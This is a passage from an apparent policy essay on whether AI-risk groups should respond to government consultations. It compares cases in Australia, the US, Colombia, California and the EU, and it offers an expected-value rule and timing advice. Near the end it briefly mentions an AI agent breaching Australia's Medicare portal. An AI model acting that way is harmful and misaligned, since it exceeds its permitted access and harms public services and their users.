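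In its report that July, NTIA took a position between the two, recommending that the government monitor the risks of open weights and prepare to act, but not restrict open weights for now. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency noted that it had sought comment but did not show how the comments had influenced the report. They also mention a speech on 21 March, six days before the deadline, in which the head of NTIA said that the agency had "listened to concerns". Without an account from the agency, there is no way to tell whether officials reached this compromise by weighing both sides or had settled on it beforehand.

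Colombia's science ministry asked for views on a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI. The draft appeared on 27 January 2024, and the consultation ran from 29 January to 6 February. The ministry did not attach the draft to its announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry announced the consultation on social media only five days before it closed. Academics sent most of the 73 responses, and Aaronson and Moreno report none from an AI-risk group.

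The ministry published the final roadmap on 12 February, six days after the consultation closed. It said that citizens' feedback had improved the text, and later told the researchers by email that its technical team had carefully analysed the responses and incorporated the relevant ones. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The ministry had time to read the 73 responses and adjust some sentences, but hardly enough to reconsider a national strategy. It had already consulted academics and industry leaders before publishing the draft, so the real opportunity to influence the roadmap had probably passed by January.

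Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments used the comments to change policy, and therefore that none was responsive. The evidence supports this for Colombia, but for the US it shows only that the agency left no visible record of using the comments.

Aaronson and Moreno's Australian evidence is hard to reconcile with their verdict. They report that the government matched public concerns to specific measures in its interim response, set up the temporary expert group in answer to calls for specialised oversight, and responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Most people would call that at least partly responsive. Aaronson and Moreno don't define how much a government would have to change to count as responsive, and they did not compare the submissions with the final text line by line. They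 may have wanted a change in law rather than an expert group that worked only until the end of September 2024. The government later dropped the guardrails, which makes their pessimism look better founded than it did on the evidence they had.

### The White House AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to produce an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House science office, OSTP, asked the public on 6 February what the plan should contain and took replies until 15 March. OSTP had no draft to show, but the order had already set the goal of sustaining American dominance in AI. The White House published more than 10,000 comments in April.

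Three teams analysed the 10,068 submissions, each using AI or separating organisations from individuals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, extracted the recommendations and built a searchable database. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 9,313 submissions, or about 93%, as coming from individuals. About 95% of those concerned copyright, often its effect on artists, and over 90% were very short, negative and without policy substance. The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, focused on the other 755, which came from organisations and academics.

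The third team, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) at Harvard, read 45 submissions closely for *The People Have Spoken*. They had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, assign up to two of six "worldviews" to each submission in the full set. One was "safety advocate", for respondents who put long-term and catastrophic risks first. In a trial, Gemini and a second model agreed on about 85% of the worldview labels. The team discarded only 485 submissions as unserious, off-topic or vague, whereas IFP considered more than 8,000 to be without substance, so the two teams evidently had very different ideas of what a useful comment is.

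Carvão and colleagues found that safety advocates were a small coalition and that Anthropic was the main one among technology companies. Of the 45 submissions they read closely, only one came from a group mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, the Center for AI Policy. There may have been somewhat more safety advocates than the labels suggest. Carvão and colleagues told the model to label a comment "national security hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in terms of strategic advantage or the national interest, and many groups writing to this administration had good reason to put a safety argument in those terms. The "safety advocate" and "national security hawk" labels also both listed "containment" as a typical phrase.

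Requests that would reduce severe risks were also more common than use of the label. Of the 4,784 recommendations IFP extracted from the organisations it considered substantive, 605 were about gathering evidence of AI risks. These included standard tests for frontier models, incident reporting and funding for a government hub of AI experts. A respondent can want these measures for ordinary reasons of security or product quality.

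OSTP released the plan on 23 July. It contained nothing on copyright, the subject that dominated the public response. Roughly 8,800 people had written about copyright, but their number did not give them influence. Trump opposed them in the speech that accompanied the plan, arguing that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. The organisations did better. According to the IAPP, the plan reflected their widespread requests for AI education, energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and companies. It left out two other common requests, a national privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses. The White House also made action against "woke AI" a top priority, though few organisations had asked for it.

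Anthropic's submission can serve as a test of how safety requests fared. Anthropic is a frontier developer with commercial interests, not an AI-risk group, but several of the requests Carvão and colleagues attribute to it are ones AI-risk groups also make.

| Anthropic's request | The plan of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Require developers to test models if there is evidence of critical national security risks | No requirement; the government evaluates models in partnership with developers |
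| Keep the AI Safety Institute in the commerce department | Institute kept under a new name, with a role in national security testing |
| Work with laboratories to improve their security | Included |
| Tighten export controls on computing hardware and make agreements with countries at risk of chip smuggling | Stronger enforcement, and pressure on allies to adopt similar controls |
| Restrict exports of certain model weights | Not included; the plan encourages open-weight models |
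| Expand energy supply for AI | Included, with faster permits |

Four of Anthropic's six requests have a recognisable counterpart in the plan. These were the four that fitted the administration's existing aims, and many other respondents made them too. IFP counted 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, and most of the 194 on export controls called for stronger or more effective controls. The plan left out the testing requirement and the restriction on weights, both of which would have limited what American companies could do. Many other organisations had also asked for some kind of guardrail, so these two requests didn't fail for lack of support among respondents.

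Matching wording doesn't prove that a submission influenced the plan here either. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, proposed an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" where organisations could exchange warnings of cyber threats, and the plan includes a centre of that name. But other industries already have such centres, and officials could easily have had the idea themselves. The origin of federal pressure against state AI laws is also unclear. The IAPP treats it as the administration's idea, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investors had all asked in their submissions for federal rules to override state ones. The White House had also supported a moratorium on state laws in Congress, so both explanations are plausible.

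AI-risk groups can infer that requests did better in this consultation if the administration could adopt them without changing direction, as it could with proposals for government testing capacity and laboratory security. The same groups would have had little chance with proposals for binding limits, however well written. Even the successful requests made it only into an advisory document, although the president signed three binding executive orders alongside it.

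### California's frontier AI report

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its sponsors included AI-risk groups. Newsom instead asked a group of academic experts to advise him on frontier models. In March 2025 they published a complete draft of their report and invited comments for three weeks. They received just over 60 submissions.

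The experts' draft already favoured several measures that AI-risk groups had sought through the bill, including transparency about safety practices, outside assessment of models and protection for whistleblowers. A group that agreed with these sections had to argue for keeping them, and comparing the texts would not show whether its argument had helped.

The experts published the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, with an account of the feedback and the changes they had made. This is the best documented of the six consultations, because readers can see which revisions the experts connected with comments without having to infer it by comparing drafts. However, readers still can't tell which changes the experts would have made anyway. The experts also wrote that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft, so new research gave them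 reason to revise the text in the same direction as the safety-minded comments.

The report led to legislation faster than the Australian papers did. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The bill's author had drawn on the report's recommendations, so a comment that improved the report could influence the law quickly. But this was possible because the governor had commissioned the report to replace a bill he had just vetoed, and because legislators were waiting for it.

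### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks. A code of practice sets out how providers can comply. The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting to outsiders in 2024 and received about 430 submissions to an initial consultation. Nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, academics, rights organisations and AI-risk groups such as SaferAI and The Future Society, then joined four working groups. They commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed in July 2025.

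AI-risk groups wanted developers to assess severe risks before release, let outsiders evaluate their models and define in advance what level of risk they would not accept. The groups also had sympathisers among the independent chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the text, a role that carries much more influence than sending a submission. These included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned of catastrophic risk, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism.

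The final chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess four risks for their most capable models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first draft included both loss of control and large-scale discrimination, but the drafters later removed discrimination from the list of risks that developers must always assess. Rights organisations objected, and Reporters Without Borders left the process over its treatment of threats to reliable information. Loss of control, the AI-risk groups' main concern, remained through three rounds of revision, while the treatment of some of the rights groups' concerns became weaker. This may reflect persuasive comments, the views of the chairs or the preferences of developers, some of whom already tested for weapons risks under their own policies.

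The process was formally open, but participants did not have equal access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, while other participants competed for attention in large online meetings. The AI Office had a reason to talk to developers, since the code is voluntary and would have achieved little if none of them signed. But developers could bargain over each draft by threatening not to sign, and Meta eventually did refuse. AI-risk groups had no comparable leverage.

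### How the cases compare

| Consultation | Submissions | Stage | Main respondents | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | 510 | Discussion paper | Individuals, firms, researchers | Expert group and a proposal for guardrails, which the government later dropped |
| US open weights, 2024 | 326 | Questions before a report | Individuals | None shown by the agency |
| Colombia, 2024 | 73 | Near-final draft | Academics | Ministry says it used responses, but marked no changes |
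| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | 10,068 | Questions before a plan | Individuals writing about copyright | Many matches with organisations' requests, none on copyright |
| California, 2025 | Just over 60 | Full draft | Organisations and experts | Published account of changes |
| EU code, 2024–25 | About 430, then comments on three drafts | Repeated drafts | Developers, academics, civil society | Visible changes between drafts, with unclear causes |

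The number of submissions to a consultation was a poor guide to their influence. In the largest consultation, the subject of most submissions was ignored, while California's, one of the smallest, produced the best account of what was changed. Colombia's was nearly as small as California's but had almost no visible result. The difference lay in how much time officials left for revision and how willing they were to explain it. California's experts spent about ten weeks on the final text after comments closed, compared with six days in Colombia.

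The stage of the policy affects what submissions can achieve, but less simply than the advice to get in early suggests. Australia and the White House both consulted before drafting a text, when respondents could in principle propose anything. In Australia this let AI-risk groups put frontier models on the agenda, but their proposals then had to survive a second consultation and a change of policy. In the US, the president had set the direction before anyone responded. California and the EU consulted on drafts, which limited the possible changes but made them much easier to see.

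In the Australian and AI Action Plan consultations, organisations with specific proposals left more visible traces in the outcome than individuals did, although the Australian government also responded to a suggestion from one anonymous individual. This is partly because a specific proposal is easier to recognise in a final text. That is probably not the whole explanation, since the individuals who responded to the AI Action Plan consultation also had a recognisable demand and did not get what they asked for.

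Whether a submission seems to have succeeded also depends on when it is judged. Good Ancestors could have counted its 2023 submission as a success in January 2024, when the government took up frontier risks and promised to consult on guardrails. By December 2025 the submission looked like a failure, except for the new institute. Eleven months later the government had announced mandatory obligations for frontier developers, with that institute doing the checks, but the legislation had not yet passed.

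## Deciding whether to answer a consultation

Good Ancestors waited more than three years for Australia to announce obligations for frontier developers, and nobody can say how much its submissions contributed. A group deciding whether to answer a new consultation knows even less about what its submission would achieve, and has to weigh a small chance of changing the policy, plus some side benefits, against hours it could spend on something else.

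### What a group can gain

A changed clause is the most valuable result, but any one submission is unlikely to produce it. A submission can also put an idea on the public record, where other people can use it later. British parliamentary committees, for example, publish the written evidence they accept. In 2018 a House of Lords committee played down the danger from superintelligent machines. *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, criticised this and could point to explicit evidence on long-term AI safety that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had sent the committee. The committee's report did not change, but the peers could not claim that nobody had raised the subject.

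Legislators may also get to know the people who submit evidence. Simon Beard and Stephen Cave, two Cambridge researchers, each wrote evidence on AI for the Lords in 2017 and later appeared as witnesses before the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. But they may equally have been invited because they held posts at well-known research centres, and a volunteer group can't count on an invitation.

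Writing a submission gives new staff good practice in being brief and meeting a deadline. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) limited responses to six sides of A4 and gave people seven weeks. Heramb Podar, who started the Effective Altruism Forum discussion about public calls for views, wrote there that early exposure to long policy reports had made it harder to write anything short. Another participant thought people early in their careers had too few ways to get policy experience.

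Officials also hear from people who think the danger is exaggerated. Wallace, in *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, told the same committee on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, that there was little to no evidence for "hyperbolic fears" such as human extinction. If AI-risk groups stay silent, officials may take this view for the consensus. Podar similarly argued that if people who worry about AI safety don't work out the technical details, someone else will, and may do so in a way that makes the concerns disappear on paper. A reply from an AI-risk group can show officials that there is disagreement, though industry will still send more replies to a large consultation.

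### Reasons to decline

A short submission takes more work than its length suggests. *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) lists five contributors besides the main author, and many AI-risk groups have fewer than six staff. A submission is also unlikely to influence the decision, even in US rulemaking.

Duplication lowers the odds further. When a House of Commons committee studied AI in 2016, four AI-risk groups wrote to it jointly, and one of them also wrote separately. Price, a co-founder of another of the four, sent a personal submission (*The Future of Artificial Intelligence*). In 2017 the Lords heard from FHI, Beard, and Beard's colleagues at a sister centre in Cambridge, whose submission Cave mainly wrote. Separate submissions can be worthwhile if they answer different questions. But where officials are looking for expertise, as Animal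 Ask points out, several groups with the same concerns will tend to repeat each other.

Some groups can also reach decision-makers more directly. PauseAI's British branch helped its supporters ask their MPs to back a law on liability for AI companies. Three supporters in Oxford got 45 minutes with their MP, who later signed the campaign's open letter. An MP can raise objections in a meeting and hear the answers, whereas someone writing a submission has to guess what the objections will be. But Animal Ask cites research on EU lobbying that found good connections useful only insofar as they let an organisation apply its expertise. A network that officials know well can also attract suspicion, as effective altruists found in London.

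Writing a submission can overlap with meetings and research. A group can take its submission to a meeting, or shorten a research paper into a submission. The case for declining a consultation is strongest when a group would have to start from nothing on a subject it doesn't plan to work on again.

### What charity law allows

Some charities don't respond to consultations because they worry that doing so would count as forbidden political activity. In the US, the UK and Australia it usually doesn't, provided the subject falls within the charity's purposes and the charity stays out of party politics.

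American charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not make lobbying on legislation a substantial part of their work. Tax law doesn't treat agency rules as legislation, so commenting on a proposed rule normally doesn't count as lobbying. Replying to a request for information usually doesn't either, but it can if the officials are helping to shape a bill and the reply is mainly meant to influence it. Supporting or opposing a bill in evidence to a congressional committee generally counts as lobbying, with exceptions such as technical advice that the committee has requested in writing. Public charities can opt for a fixed limit on lobbying spending, which starts at 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual charitable spending. Private foundations face a near-total ban on lobbying but may comment on regulations.

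In England and Wales, a charity may campaign to change law or policy if this supports its charitable purposes, though political activity can't become the reason it exists. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators and broadly similar rules. Charities routinely use this freedom. Privacy International, a registered charity, told a parliamentary committee in its *PI response to inquiry of UK JCHR on human rights and AI* (2025) that the harmful effects of AI already in use needed urgent attention.

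Australian law is the most explicit. The Charities Act 2013 recognises promoting or opposing a change in law, policy or practice as a charitable purpose, as long as it furthers another charitable purpose. A charity may not have the purpose of promoting or opposing a party or candidate. In all three countries, a group should also check its constitution and the terms of its grants, which may be stricter than the law.

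### Did early submissions make AI risk respectable in Britain?

In the forum discussion, Podar argued that governments tend to move in small steps, so a proposal does better if it builds on existing policy. Replying to Podar's call for more submissions, one participant suspected that earlier ones had "played a big role in introducing and normalising xrisk research ideas" in Britain before 2023, when the government set up a taskforce on frontier AI and hosted the first global AI Safety Summit. If so, years of submissions with no visible result may still have been worth writing.

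The reply linked to three submissions, from 2016, 2017 and 2022. Four organisations wrote the first: FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Global Priorities Project (an effective altruist policy group) and the Future of Life Institute (an American non-profit). They sent it to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which received 67 submissions and invited FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt to be one of its 12 witnesses. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), he said that experts typically gave human-level AI about a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He advised MPs to make rules that would still work if AI became far more capable.

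The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) also cites the submission's proposal for a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on fertility treatment in the 1980s. The MPs then recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to set principles and advise on any regulation needed. The submission may have influenced this recommendation, but another respondent had proposed a Warnock-style commission too, and the innovation charity Nesta had published a similar idea before the inquiry opened. The MPs' list of key ethical issues covered bias, privacy, accountability, transparency, safety and the checking of systems, but did not mention catastrophe.

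The reply's 2017 example is the written evidence that several AI-risk researchers sent to the House of Lords AI committee. Beard's submission included a section on catastrophic risk from future AI. The peers received 223 pieces of evidence and spoke to 57 witnesses, including FHI's director, Nick Bostrom. Their report, *AI in the UK* (2018), nevertheless dealt mostly with narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. They wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI and, in a passage that The Entrepreneurs Network quotes, that the real risks were "far more mundane". If submissions were making extreme AI risk respectable, they had not yet done so with this committee, which was best placed to notice. The peers did cite a report on malicious uses of AI that FHI and CSER had written with others, so the same institutes had some influence through research.

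By 2022 the requests had become much more practical. CLTR published the last of the three submissions, *Future of compute review*, which came from a group of AI governance experts in academia, industry and government. They asked the government to give academics, including safety researchers, more computing power, and to explore monitoring AI developers' large-scale computing. Officials could do both without accepting any particular view about extinction.

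The reply mentioned "many more" submissions, and these are easy to find. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, explained to a Lords committee how CSER defines extreme risks. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021), in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, answered a government call on national resilience. Jess Whittlestone co-wrote both, and later co-wrote CLTR's evidence to the Commons on AI governance. So a small group kept raising the subject with officials for six years.

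However, the change in 2023 has other good explanations, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eight weeks later, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard from two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Cohen warned that advanced AI "could kill everyone", according to The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*, which also reported that recent advances had revived such fears. The timing fits ChatGPT's release much better than a slow build-up of submissions, especially given the Lords' scepticism in 2018.

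Famous people had also raised the subject before it appeared in the submissions. The chair opened the first hearing in 2016 by quoting Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and later asked about an article by Stephen Hawking and other scientists. One of Hawking's co-authors, Max Tegmark, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so AI-risk groups may deserve some credit for the warnings too, though for newspaper articles and public statements rather than submissions.

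The effect of personal networks is harder to separate from that of submissions, because the same people were active in both. CSER helped organise an event on AI policy in September 2015, before the first of the three submissions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Exchange* (2015). Osborne spoke there about automation and testified to the Commons committee the next year, so MPs already knew him in 2023. On 19 July 2017, the day the Lords issued their call for evidence, Bostrom and a CSER researcher spoke at a meeting in Parliament on how to make AI safe. Martin Rees, a member of the Lords and co-founder of CSER, chaired the meeting, according to APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*.

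Such contacts could last. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanking a young AI-risk researcher at Cambridge during a Lords debate in July 2023. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) shows that two and a half years later he secured a debate of his own and warned that there might be only five years left to protect humanity from superintelligence.

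Submissions also play a small role in CSER's own account of its influence. *Existential Risk*, which the University of Cambridge wrote for a national assessment of university research, lists the centre's effects on policy. Most came through workshops, invitations, a parliamentary group that its researchers helped to create, and published research. It singles out only two written submissions, both to the European Commission, and credits them "alongside extensive discussions" with the Commission's expert group. The university had good reason to claim influence on Parliament through written evidence if it could document any. But it had limited space, and a gradual change in what officials consider respectable is hard to document.

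ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation either, because every government saw it, but Britain was the one that called a summit on the risks of frontier AI. British officials were readier to see ChatGPT as a sign of those risks, plausibly because of a decade of work by FHI and CSER. Submissions were part of that work and probably helped a little, mainly by giving officials people to call and proposals to use. I don't think this evidence shows that they played "a big role". Even a small role might justify the hours, but the people who benefited wrote repeatedly and had research institutes behind them, so a group that sends one submission a year has less reason to expect the same benefit.

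### Animal Ask's study of consultations

The most thorough effective altruist study of whether consultations are worth an organisation's time is about animals. Animal Ask considered a proposal for a new organisation of two or three people who would build a database of places that regularly hold consultations, watch for ones that affect animals, write submissions, and help local groups do the same. The idea was that large charities already answer the obvious consultations but miss those in small jurisdictions and in neighbouring fields, such as fisheries or the control of invasive species.

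Animal Ask examined six cases, which it chose partly because it knew them and partly to show how much consultations vary.

| Consultation | Responses | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| EU animal welfare law | 59,281 | Commission agreed to major reforms, then put off all but one |
| UK animal transport | 11,395 | Export ban confirmed, some journey limits loosened |
| UK welfare labelling | 1,633 | Government dropped the plan |
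| Singapore, insects as food | 53 | Government allowed 16 species |
| South Australia, plan to protect two birds of prey | 26 | Several small additions |
| Canada, nutrients in fish feed | 6 | Nobody had raised animal welfare |

Animal Ask prefers neglected consultations like the last three, where a group is more likely to have something new to say and has fewer rivals for officials' attention. The South Australian case best supports this preference. Officials listed every point in the submissions and explained what they did about it. After four submissions warned that power lines could electrocute the birds, officials added a plan to manage the danger. They also named tourism as a threat because of a single submission.

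The other two small cases are weaker evidence. No animal group seems to have answered the Canadian consultation. Singapore's food agency had already concluded that it should allow edible insects, and it went ahead despite objections, which were mostly about health or disgust. Animal Ask thinks submissions from animal groups would have been valuable in both places, which is reasonable but untested. Officials may also have accepted the South Australian changes because they were small.

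The labelling case led Animal Ask to lower its estimate of the power of consultations. The British government had asked for views on compulsory labels showing how farmers had kept their animals. Individuals sent 93% of the responses, and both the public and the charities favoured compulsory labels. Industry preferred its own scheme, and about half of it opposed any reform. The government first planned a further consultation, then dropped the idea after a coalition of industry bodies argued that labels would be expensive and would not inform shoppers well. The EU case should probably have lowered the estimate again. The public side won that consultation too, but the Commission abandoned or delayed most of its promises after intense lobbying by the meat industry, at a time when food prices were also rising.

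Animal Ask judged consultations a useful way to lobby, though its earlier review had concluded that nobody should take precise estimates of lobbying's effect at face value.

The search for neglected consultations transfers well to AI, where Good Ancestors already answers consultations on subjects such as consumer law. The labelling case transfers too, as Australia's abandoned guardrails show. Focusing on small jurisdictions transfers less well. A rule on fish feed helps the fish wherever it applies, but a few countries host most frontier AI developers, so an AI consultation elsewhere may be neglected because its outcome would have little effect. Before answering one, an AI-risk group would need some reason to think that larger countries might copy the result, or that developers would have to comply to sell in that jurisdiction.

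### A rule for deciding

A group can set out the choice as a simple sum:

**Net value = (p × V) + B − C**

Here *p* is the chance that the submission causes a change that would not have happened without it. The other three terms can be measured in hours of the group's own work. *V* is the value of that change, or how many hours the group would give up to get it for certain. *B* is the value of the side benefits, and *C* is the time the submission takes, which would otherwise go to the group's next-best project.

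It helps to split *p* into three probabilities: that the consultation leads to any policy, that such a policy contains what the group asked for, and that the submission is the reason it does. The numbers below are invented. The first column is for a national request with thousands of responses, like the one for the White House's AI Action Plan. The second is for a regulator's consultation on how companies should report AI incidents, to which twenty people respond.

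| Invented input | Crowded national request | Small technical consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a policy follows | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that it contains the group's request | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that the submission made the difference | 2% | 25% |
| **Chance of a counterfactual change (*p*)** | **0.1%** | **3%** |
| Value of the change (*V*) | 20,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Expected value (*p* × *V*) | 20 hours | 60 hours |
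| Side benefits (*B*) | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost (*C*) | 60 hours | 40 hours |
| **Net value** | **−30 hours** | **+25 hours** |

The national policy is worth ten times as much, but the small consultation is the better one to answer, mostly because of the difference in the third row. Dozens of organisations ask for the same thing in the crowded consultation, so the government would probably have made the same decision without this group's letter.

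Mistakes in that row also matter most. If the submission to the crowded request has a 10% chance of making the difference instead of 2%, the result is +50 hours. If the chance for the small consultation is 5% instead of 25%, its result falls to −23 hours. Doubling the side benefits changes neither decision. Doubling the hours spent would also make the small consultation not worth answering, but a group can estimate those hours fairly well and stop when it has used them up. It has no such control over *p*, and a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

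*V* affects the result of the calculation as much as *p* does, but much of the uncertainty about *V* applies equally to the group's other work. If severe AI risk is twice as important as the group thought, an hour on its other projects is also worth about twice as much, so *V* measured in hours hardly changes.

Since nobody can estimate *p* precisely, it may be easier to calculate how high *p* must be to justify a response. With these costs and benefits, the crowded request is worth answering if *p* is above 0.25% (one in 400), and the small consultation if it is above 1.75% (about one in 57). The group can then judge whether its chances are above the threshold, given who else is likely to write and how much officials can still change.

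A negative result is sometimes a reason to spend less time on a submission rather than to decline. If the group can adapt an existing text in 15 hours and nothing else changes, the result for the crowded request rises to +15.

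## Choosing when to take part

A submission can only affect what officials have not yet decided, so its chance of making a difference depends heavily on when it arrives. Most policies go through six stages, although governments sometimes skip one or return to an earlier one.

| Stage | What a group can still change | Main channels |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Whether officials see a problem, and which department takes it on | Meetings, research, parliamentary inquiries, US petitions for a rule |
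| Drafting | Scope, definitions and the options that officials compare | Requests for information, calls for evidence, workshops, meetings |
| Formal consultation | Single provisions, thresholds, exemptions, start dates | Written submissions |
| Final text | Clauses of a bill, but little in a regulation | Legislators, White House review of US rules |
| Implementation | Guidance, technical standards, codes of practice | Regulators, standards bodies, expert groups |
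| Review | Whether to extend, weaken or repeal the policy | Official reviews, inquiries, petitions, courts |

Officials make their broadest choices while drafting, and the law can then limit how far they depart from those choices. Yackee notes in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* that US courts often criticize a final rule that goes beyond the scope of the proposal. An agency that finds a comment persuasive but far from its draft may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again, so it has a strong reason not to adopt the idea. Legislators, by contrast, can amend a bill until they pass it.

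Laws often leave the details to later documents, as the EU's AI Act did with its code of practice, and a group that arrives late can still try to influence those. If it can't get a provision into a bill, it can also ask the government to commit to reviewing the question. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British government promised in November 2026 to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

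### Influence before a proposal

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied the whole life of 90 rules in which the EPA limited toxic air pollution from industry. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives their main results:

| Period | Who took part | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal (almost four years on average) | 178 contacts per rule; industry had 170 times as many as public interest groups and 10 times as many as state regulators | EPA wrote the proposal |
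| Proposal to final rule (18 months on average) | Industry sent 81% of comments, governments 7%, public interest groups 4% | 83% of the changes weakened the rule |
| After the final rule | Public interest groups were almost as active as industry | EPA changed about 70% of the rules, usually after a petition |

The EPA had more than twice as many contacts before proposing a rule as it received comments afterwards. The average was 178 contacts per rule, so the ratio of 170 to one means that public interest groups had at most about one per rule.

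These figures measure activity better than influence. The EPA presumably needed data on emissions and costs that only the factories had, so some contacts may have been requests for facts. The 83% figure is also hard to interpret, because the EPA may have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting industry to bargain them down. Wagner and colleagues discuss this possibility.

Public interest groups mainly influenced when the EPA issued rules. According to Jotwell, the agency issued 73% of the rules after a court set a deadline at such a group's request. AI-risk groups could do the same only where a statute requires an agency to act, and most requests for information don't stem from such a requirement.

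Yackee examined more directly whether private contact before a proposal changes what agencies do. She studied 19 rules from seven transport agencies, using government documents and a telephone survey, and followed 133 interested parties. Off-the-record conversations with officials sometimes influenced the content of proposals, even after she accounted for more public ways of taking part. She also found suggestive evidence that such conversations helped get some rules withdrawn. An AI-risk group that waits for the formal consultation may therefore never see a proposal it would have supported.

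She thinks this is because officials drafting a rule lack technical data and don't know who will oppose the rule or where it will be hard to apply. In a conversation, a lobbyist can hear an official's doubts and come back with an answer. However, all 19 rules began with a published notice asking for views, so these agencies had already chosen to seek outside help. Agencies that draft in private may be less open to it.

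In *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, Libgober (2020) used share prices to compare meetings with comments. He studied the financial rules that the US Federal Reserve wrote under the Dodd–Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis. In the minutes and hours after the Fed published a proposal, firms that had met its officials gained tens of billions of dollars more in value than expected. They also did better than their most similar competitors that had not met officials, though by a smaller margin. Firms that had sent comments did hardly any better after the final rule than similar firms that had not.

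Libgober thinks meetings work better because they reach senior officials while they still have the most freedom to choose. He is cautious about claiming causation, since the Fed might have agreed to meet firms whose interests it already meant to protect. Share prices also can't measure what a charity gains from a rule.

All three studies support early contact, but they mostly describe companies with lawyers, data and access. A small AI-risk group can't get 178 meetings, but it can answer the public requests that agencies issue before they start drafting. Yackee cites research by Naughton and colleagues, who found that formal comments at this stage can influence agencies' decisions. If the group has to choose, it should usually put more effort into an early request with an uncertain outcome than into a nearly finished text, provided that officials have some plan to turn the answers into policy.

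### How timing goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to respond after officials have already decided. When officials leave only a few days for revision (Colombia allowed six), a short note that corrects one error makes more sense than a long argument for a different strategy.

Groups also ask for things the officials reading the submission can't grant. For example, a government team consulting on how developers should test a model for dangerous abilities can't create a licensing law. If the submission is mostly about licensing, the team learns little it can use, and the people who could introduce the law never see the proposal. The group should answer the technical question and send its licensing proposal to legislators or ministers.

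Short deadlines are hard to meet for groups that have not agreed their positions in advance. Colombia allowed nine days, and the British call for evidence on AI growth labs closed on 2 January. Under the British government's consultation principles, departments should consider the effect of holidays, but a group can't rely on them to do so. Drafting is often only part of the delay, since trustees may need to approve the text and partner organisations to sign it. A group can save time by getting its main requests approved before any consultation opens.

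A change of government can undo a year of work. Six months after NTIA's report on open model weights, Donald Trump became president, and his administration soon asked for views on its own AI plan. A group that had spent its time and money on NTIA's 52 sub-questions would have had little left for the new request. It is safer to keep some staff time in reserve when an election or leadership contest is ahead. But work done before an election isn't always lost. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, began under Rishi Sunak and has outlasted his government.

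Technical claims can also go out of date before anyone reads them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A submission written in October with the latest figures would have badly understated the problem by December. Statements that AI can't yet do something are especially risky. It helps to date every figure and to base the argument on a trend or a mechanism, so that it holds when the figures change.

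Even facts about the policy process can go out of date. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), addressed to the prime minister and dated 1 December, criticises the government for not answering a parliamentary report on AI and human rights. This was probably true when the signatories wrote the letter in mid-November, but the government replied on 20 November, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

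### When incidents and elections reopen a question

Officials sometimes reopen a question they had settled, as Australia did after an AI agent breached its Medicare portal. The political scientist John Kingdon called such opportunities policy windows and argued that they close quickly and favour people who already have a proposal.

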